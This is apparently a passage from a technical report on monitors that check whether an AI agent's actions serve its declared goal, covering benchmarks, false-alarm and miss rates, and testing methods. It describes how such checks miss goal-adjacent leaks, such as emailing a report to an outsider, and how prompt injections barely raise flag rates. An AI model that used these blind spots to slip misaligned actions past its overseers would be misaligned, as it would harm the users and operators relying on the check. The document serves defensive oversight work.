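A refusal should come with a reason, so that the agent can change its approach. Auto mode sends the reason back to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent then usually needs one extra attempt. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode turns to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

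The check must also distinguish refusals from failures to answer. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model to give a structured explanation with its decision, 117 to 124 of its 160 answers were unusable, and the software blocked all of those operations. Forcing the output into a valid format made every answer usable. Without that fix, an agent could abandon a legitimate step because the model judging it had made a formatting mistake.

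Questions to the user work best when they are rare and concern a real choice. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run a single command but reject 39 percent of plans. So if the mail system blocks the report, the check could show the user the agent's whole alternative plan, including what it would remove from the report and who would receive the rest, instead of asking them to approve each command.

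## Measuring how often the check is wrong

Every check described so far raises some false alarms and misses some misaligned actions, and a builder should know both rates before using one. Papers on judge models usually report enough figures to calculate these rates. Papers on goal recognition instead report how often a program finds a hidden goal, so readers have to convert those scores into error rates.

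### Accuracy, spread and precision

Most recognition papers measure accuracy as the percentage of problems where the true goal is among the goals the recogniser returns. This measure favours recognisers that return many goals, because one that always returns the whole list is never wrong. In the sales report example, a recogniser that returns all three goals after find_report counts as correct, even though it has ruled out none of them.

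For this reason, papers report the spread next to the accuracy. Some also report precision. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* defines precision as the average score over all problems, where a correct answer scores 1 divided by the number of goals returned and a wrong answer scores 0. An answer with all three goals for the sales report has a spread of 3 and scores 33 percent.

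*The More the Merrier* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2020) shows, for landmark methods in 14 planning domains, that accuracy can rise substantially without any improvement in recognition. The table gives the results when the recogniser had seen 10 percent of the actions.

| Method | Accuracy | Spread | Accuracy divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score, top goals only | 63.4% | 1.60 | 40% |
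| Plain score, all goals within 10 points of the top | 88.7% | 3.38 | 26% |
| Weighted score, top goals only | 56.7% | 1.15 | 49% |

The most accurate method has the worst ratio, and the least accurate has the best. The same pattern appears in the comparison of ways to find landmarks. With the 10-point threshold, an exhaustive search is more accurate than an incomplete one that finds little more than half as many landmarks (88.7 against 83.6 percent), but the incomplete search has the better ratio (30 against 26 percent).

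Precision figures from different papers may not be comparable, because precision can be calculated in different ways. Suppose a recogniser returns only the true goal in one problem, and the true goal plus two others in the next. Gusmão and colleagues divide accuracy (here 1) by the average number of goals returned (here 2), which gives 50 percent. Averaging the scores of the two problems gives (1 + 1/3)/2, or 67 percent.

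Scores also depend on how hard the problems are. A random guess is right 50 percent of the time with two candidate goals, but only 5 percent of the time with twenty. *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques* (2020) argues that earlier papers scored nearly 100 percent with very few observations because their test cases were simple.

### Language models on planning benchmarks

The zero-shot study compared four language models with a landmark method in four planning domains: stacking blocks, a simple campus, truck deliveries, and robots at a dock. Each model received the action model, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, with no worked examples. It had to give every goal a likelihood and return the goal or goals it rated most likely. The study used 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with the full plan.

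| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% seen | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.5 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

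GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had by far the highest accuracy when shown only 10 percent of the plan. But it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, and its precision was lower. With the full plan, the two were about equally good. GPT-4o scored about 44 percent with both 10 percent of the plan and the full plan, and less in between, so it gained nothing from seeing more of the plan. Qwen often returned no goal.

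GPT-4o's accuracy in the campus domain was 100 percent at every level. The paper suggests that general knowledge is enough when there are only two familiar goals. But at the 10 percent level, GPT-4o's precision was 53.3 percent over 15 problems, which means it returned both goals in 14 of them.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4. The comparison may also depend on how much text each model generated. GPT-OSS produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens per problem, GPT-5.4 about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. Because the prompt asked for the likelihoods before the explanation, a model that didn't reason beforehand had to choose the numbers first and justify them afterwards. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. The paper doesn't show whether GPT-4o would do better if it reasoned first.

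The order of the goals mattered too. The models gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the one at the top. A check that always lists the declared goal first could therefore approve too many actions, so the software should shuffle the list.

### From recognition scores to false alarms and misses

Suppose a verifier flags a run whenever the declared goal is not among the goals the recogniser ranks highest. Every agent in the benchmark pursues its true goal, so if that is also the declared goal, the agent is faithful and any flag is a false alarm. With the landmark method, the verifier would flag a faithful agent in 55 percent of cases after seeing 10 percent of the actions, 31 percent after half and 1 percent after all of them.

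To estimate misses, suppose instead that the declared goal is one of the wrong candidates, chosen at random. The verifier misses the problem if the recogniser returns that candidate. The average number of wrong goals returned is the spread minus the accuracy (written as a fraction), so the chance of a miss is

(spread − accuracy) / (number of candidates − 1).

The block-stacking problems have about 20 candidates each, which gives these approximate rates.

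| Recogniser | False alarms, 10% seen | Misses, 10% seen | False alarms, 100% seen | Misses, 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 56% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37% | 31% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 30% | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 25% | 59% | 8% |

GPT-OSS raises fewer early false alarms than the landmark method, but it misses far more agents with the wrong goal. In the campus domain at 10 percent, GPT-4o would raise no false alarms but would miss 93 percent of these agents.

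Misses could be more frequent in practice than in the table, because attackers don't choose their goals at random. Sending the report to an outsider shares four of its five steps with the declared goal, while two random block towers may have little in common.

The rule itself causes many of the early false alarms, and a verifier that approves shared steps avoids them. The landmark method's plain score is also biased toward goals that need few steps, such as deletion.

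The benchmark also selects actions at random from the whole plan, so "10 percent" of them can include the last step. A check 10 percent of the way through a real run has seen only the first steps. In the sales report example, an action picked at random from the five has a one in five chance of being send_to_Dana, which identifies the goal. The agent's real first action is always open_drive or open_mail, and neither identifies the goal. Early in a run, then, a check has less evidence than the benchmark suggests, although its record has no gaps. Only the results for the full plan apply directly to a real run, at the point when the agent proposes its last action.

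The study also excludes what Pereira and colleagues call noisy observations, which include actions outside the plan, such as opening the report to check the month. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a check would flag a careful agent for an extra but legitimate step.

### Logs of real people

Planners generated the runs in these benchmarks, so the runs contain no mistyped commands or attempts to use the wrong tool. Recognition is much harder when people produce the log.

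The University of Rochester's *Linux Plan Corpus* contains 547 sessions from 2003 in which students and staff used Linux commands to attempt a task given in English, such as finding a file with a certain name. Users reported success in 457 of them. The university's *Monroe Plan Corpus* instead contains 5,000 sessions that a planner generated by randomly choosing disaster-response goals and ways to reach them.

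Blaylock and Allen, in *Recognizing Instantiated Goals using Statistical Methods*, tested the same recogniser on both. From training sessions, it learns how common each kind of goal is and how often one type of action follows another when someone pursues that goal. It then picks the goal with the highest value of

P(*G*) × Π P(*A*ᵢ | *A*ᵢ₋₁, *G*),

where *A*ᵢ is the type of the *i*th action. If its confidence is too low, it makes no prediction.

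| | Linux | Monroe |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions used | 457 | 5,000 |
| Kinds of goal | 19 | 10 |
| Average actions per session | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| Predictions that were correct (precision) | 37.6% | 95.6% |
| Correct predictions per opportunity (recall) | 22.9% | 55.2% |
| Sessions that ended with the correct prediction | 37.4% | 96.4% |

Precision has a different meaning here, the share of predictions that were correct. The recogniser can make one prediction after each action, so the two measures together show how often it was wrong. On the Linux logs, it made a prediction after about 61 percent of actions (22.9 / 37.6) and a wrong one after about 38 percent. On Monroe, it made a wrong prediction after about 2.5 percent. A verifier that raised an alarm whenever the prediction differed from the declared goal would therefore raise about 15 times as many false alarms per action on the human Linux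 logs as on Monroe.

Part of this gap arose because the Monroe recogniser had 4,500 training sessions and only about half as many goals to choose from. But many of the errors came from human behaviour. One user who had to find a file kept trying `grep`, a command that searches for text inside files, and the recogniser predicted for the rest of the session that the user was looking for text. Blaylock and Allen (2004) add in *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition* that the recogniser confused similar goals, such as finding a file by its name and finding one by its extension. It also mistook steps for goals. Moving a file starts with finding it, and the recogniser often predicted that finding it was the whole task.

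A verifier already has the declared goal, so it can accept finding the file as a step towards moving it. A user who chooses the wrong command is still a problem. Ning and colleagues would count an agent as aligned if it picked the wrong tool while genuinely trying to reach the goal, but its actions would fit another goal better.

The Linux results would probably have been worse if Blaylock and Allen had not cleaned the data. They left out the 90 sessions that had not ended in reported success and discarded mistyped commands. Cleaning agent logs in the same way would remove many of the runs in which a check is most needed.

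Their scores for complete goals, with details such as the file or place filled in, are also easy to misread. On Monroe, 93.1 percent of these predictions were correct, but the recogniser could leave a detail blank when its confidence was low, and its correct predictions included only about a fifth of the details. For the sales report, "send a file to someone" would count as correct. A verifier needs the recipient's name, because that is the only difference between the declared goal and the leak.

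Students' logs are difficult for similar reasons. According to Mirsky, Gal and Shieber (2017), people using educational software switch between activities, take unnecessary actions and make mistakes. Earlier recognisers for such software worked only on finished logs, where later actions help to explain earlier ones, but a check that runs before each action can't use later actions.

Amir and Gal, in *Plan Recognition in Virtual Laboratories*, studied college students who used a simulated chemistry laboratory. The students repeated activities, mixed them together and worked by trial and error. The plan recognition algorithm recognised processes such as titration and dilution, found partial solutions, and isolated sequences of actions that belonged to a single error. A check also needs to treat a failed attempt as one episode, because otherwise each step could trigger a separate alarm.

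Uzan, Dekel and colleagues (2015) later compared their algorithm with the best earlier ones in *Plan Recognition for Exploratory Learning Environments Using Interleaved Temporal Search*, using logs from a chemistry program and a statistics program. Their algorithm outperformed the others when judged against a domain expert's interpretation of the logs. Comparison with one expert can't show how often another expert would have interpreted the same log differently. The same uncertainty applies when a builder labels agent logs.

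### Generated libraries and a real one

Farias, Hilgert and colleagues point out in *Automatic Generation of Plan Libraries for Plan Recognition Performance Evaluation* that researchers seldom test library-based recognisers on the same domain. They propose generating plan libraries at random, with settings for properties such as size and depth.

In *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms through Standard Libraries*, Mirsky, Galun and colleagues (2018) used generated plan libraries to compare PHATT, which builds explanations one action at a time, with SBR, which marks a single graph. Their baseline library had five goals, two levels and 100 basic actions, and they varied one property at a time over 800 runs. SBR was at least about ten times as fast in every setting. Making the library deeper slowed both programs more than any other change. The comparison measured time and memory but not accuracy,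 since both programs are meant to return every valid explanation.

SBR and PHATT returned the same explanations in all but two of the 800 runs. In those two, PHATT found one more explanation because it lets an agent leave a plan, start another and come back to the first. Mirsky and colleagues also tried a library for TinkerPlots, a statistics program in which students build a model, run it and plot the results. After four actions, SBR returned 2 explanations and PHATT returned 6,000. The main reason is that a task in this library can include itself as a subtask. PHATT can nest such tasks to any depth, while SBR can use only the plans it laid out at the start.

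On the real library, the choice between the two programs could affect which actions the check accepts. If an agent starts writing a message, goes back to the drive for a second file and then finishes the message, a program that can't return to an earlier plan may find no explanation for these actions and raise a false alarm. A builder who tested only on generated libraries would instead conclude that the choice mainly affects speed.

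Generated libraries are still useful for testing particular weaknesses. The generator by Farias and colleagues can copy a chosen share of the plans and change only the last step of each copy, which produces pairs like the emails to Dana and the outsider. A check that does well on random rivals may do badly on such pairs.

### When misaligned actions are rare

Benchmarks for judge models contain a much higher proportion of misaligned actions than ordinary use does, so they overstate the precision the judges would have in practice.

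In its best benchmark result, DeAction caught 76.8 percent of the misaligned steps and wrongly flagged about 6.8 percent of the aligned ones.

Now suppose that only one step in a hundred is misaligned and that both error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are misaligned and DeAction catches about 77 of them. It also flags 6.8 percent of the 9,900 aligned steps, or about 676. Only 77 of its 753 flags are correct, about one in ten. In general, if *m* is the share of misaligned steps, *r* the share of those that the check catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

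*mr* / (*mr* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

| Misaligned steps | Correct flags | Aligned steps flagged for each misaligned step caught |
|---|---|---|
| 44 in 100 (the benchmark) | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10 in 100 | 56% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 89 |

If one step in a hundred is misaligned, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent for half the flags to be correct. Auto mode has a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent and misses 17 percent of overeager actions. At those rates, about two in three of its flags would be correct.

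Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is not a useful measure here. If one step in a hundred is misaligned, DeAction would judge about 93 percent of steps correctly, while a program that approves everything would judge about 99 percent correctly and catch no misaligned steps.

False alarms also add up over a run. If they were independent, a rate of 6.8 percent per action would interrupt about 30 percent of faithful runs with five actions, such as the sales report, and 76 percent of those with 20. At 0.4 percent, the figures would be 2 and 8 percent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in tasks that the check interprets incorrectly, so fewer runs would be interrupted, but some would be interrupted several times.

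DeAction's live tests suggest that a check's error rates in ordinary use differ from those on the benchmark, though the calculation assumes they are the same. With GPT-5.1 Instant as the judge, precision and recall on the benchmark imply false alarms on about 25 percent of aligned steps. In live use on ordinary tasks without attacks, the same judge flagged 15.9 percent of all steps. Even if nearly all of those flags were wrong, the false alarm rate was well below 25 percent. One likely reason is that the benchmark leaves out easy steps such as waiting.

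In the live tests, DeAction flagged 17.8 percent of steps on tasks with prompt injections, hardly more than on tasks without them, so someone watching only the flag rate would barely notice an attack.

### Testing a check on the builder's own logs

No published score can replace a test on the tasks and tools that the check will handle. Such a test could go as follows.

1. Collect complete runs from the agent's own logs, including failed and abandoned ones, and keep the dull steps. Set some runs aside and don't look at them while adjusting the prompt or the thresholds.
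2. Have at least two people label every action without seeing the check's verdict. They need a written guide, because its rules affect the result. Ning and colleagues told annotators to prefer "aligned" if an action could plausibly support the task, and a stricter guide would have turned some false alarms into correct flags. The annotators could also see the screen after the action. That makes the labels more reliable, but some of the misses may be actions whose harm nobody could have foreseen.
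3. Measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa. If two people each label 1 percent of steps misaligned at random, they agree on 98 percent of steps and their kappa is 0. Keep the steps they can't agree on as a separate group, since these are the ones where the check should probably ask the user.
4. Add misaligned actions, because ordinary logs contain too few. In the example with 10,000 steps, DeAction misses 23 misaligned steps among more than 9,200 that it approves. Labelling 500 of the approved steps would turn up only one or two. The added actions should include prompt injections, mistakes and rivals that differ from the task only in the last step.
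5. Run the check on each action with only the information it would have at that moment, and count false alarms on the ordinary runs and misses on the added actions.

Planted mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones. Among misaligned actions not caused by an attack, DeAction caught 72.5 percent in the runs where Ning and colleagues had inserted a mistake and 66.5 percent in the other runs. The difference could be due to chance, but reporting natural and planted mistakes separately is still worthwhile, as is adding every real incident to the test set.

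Both error rates need a confidence interval, because a small test can make a check look much more accurate than it is. A check that misses none of 60 misaligned actions could still have a true miss rate of 5 percent. Suppose the builder's test has 1,980 legitimate steps with 40 false alarms, and 200 misaligned steps with 30 misses. The false alarm rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.7 percent. The miss rate is 15 percent, with an interval from about 11 to 21 percent. These intervals assume that steps are independent, but steps from the same run tend to succeed or fail together. The builder should therefore calculate the intervals by resampling whole runs, which usually makes them wider.

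An average can also hide the steps that cause the trouble. The 40 false alarms might be distributed like this:

| Kind of legitimate step | Steps | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| Recovery from a failure | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Clean-up | 80 | 8 | 10% |

More than half of the false alarms come from 9 percent of the steps, so the builder could change how the check handles recovery and clean-up and leave the rest alone. Misses also need to be broken down by what the action does and whether anyone can undo it. If the 30 misses were all unnecessary clicks, the check might be good enough to use, but not if ten of them were emails to outsiders.
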